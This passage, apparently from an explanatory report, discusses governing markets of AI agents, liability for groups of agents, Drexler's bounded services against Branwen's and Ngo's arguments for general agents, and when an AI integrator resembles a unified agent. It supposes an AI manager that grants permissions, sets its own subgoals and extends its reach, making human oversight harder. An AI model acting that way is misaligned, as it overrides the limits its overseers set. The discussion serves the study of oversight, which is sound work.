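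They expect the problem of many hands to make it hard to hold such systems accountable, and they doubt that central oversight will always be possible, so they propose rules for the market in which agents interact. Every agent would have a verified legal owner, and agents that take on risky work would pay a deposit, which they would lose if negligent. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt trading if activity rose suddenly. These measures would serve some of the functions of an integrating agent without requiring one.

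Tomašev and colleagues argue that lawmakers and engineers could find a way to hold a group of AI agents liable for harm the whole group causes, much as company law can hold a firm liable as a single entity. The comparison is strongest for a group with stable membership, its own money and a way of making decisions. Agents that meet in a market for a few minutes have none of these. By List's test they are more like the strikers than like a firm, so the law would need to assign responsibility for the result to someone outside the group, such as the company that runs the market.

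### Would an AI integrator bring back the unified agent?

If bounded services need an AI system to direct them, that system might become the single powerful agent that Drexler hoped to avoid.

Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that coordinating and planning can be bounded services too. One system can propose a plan, others can criticise it or suggest alternatives, and people can choose between them. He accepts that automated control has advantages where decisions must be very fast, as in financial trading. Strategic decisions are usually slower, so people with good AI advisers would gain little by giving up the final say.

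The writer Gwern Branwen had argued the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A system that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it, so a competitor that lets its system act will be faster. Branwen also argued that a system learns and reasons better if it can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. On this view, a company that keeps its integrator bounded will lose business to one that does not.

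Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) gives another reason to expect general systems. Developers can train an AI system on millions of short tasks, but they cannot give it millions of attempts at running a company. Ngo expects AI to do such jobs by generalising from what it has learned on other tasks. Integrating a large pipeline may be such a job, because every pipeline is different and some failures take months to appear.

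Developments since then give each side some support. Many components are now general-purpose models, as Ngo's argument would suggest, but companies often confine them to narrow roles. Reid and colleagues found that businesses strictly limit customer-facing agents to protect their reputations and, in some industries, to satisfy regulators. Consumers can use much freer assistants without anyone's approval. The pressure Branwen describes therefore seems weaker where the organisation that deploys an agent also has to answer for its mistakes.

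Whether an AI integrator resembles a unified agent depends largely on how much it is allowed to do.

| Integrator | What it can do | Resemblance to a unified agent |
|---|---|---|
| Program that compares contracts | Reject a connection before the system runs | None |
| Dose checker | Hold back a letter if its dose differs from the one dictated | Very little |
| Orchestrator | Assign tasks, replace a failing service and call a person | Some, since it tracks the system and pursues a set goal |
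| AI manager with a broad goal | Choose new services, grant permissions and set its own subgoals | Strong |

An orchestrator may well count as an agent under List's conditions, since it represents the state of the system, has a goal and acts to achieve it. But those conditions are easy to meet, and an orchestrator that produces one letter and then stops is still a bounded service. The AI manager comes much closer to what Drexler wanted to avoid, because its goal is broad and it can extend its own reach. But if patchwork AGI can form without an AI manager, keeping AI managers out of a market would not remove the risk entirely.

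A person or organisation would still have to answer for what an AI integrator did, and a powerful integrator could make that harder. If the hospital let an AI manager replace any service that performed badly, the system could change several times in a week, and Monday's sample of letters might reveal little about the system running on Friday. The safety manager would still have the authority to suspend the system but would understand it less well. The hospital could avoid this by having software compare the doses in every letter and requiring a person to approve each new supplier.
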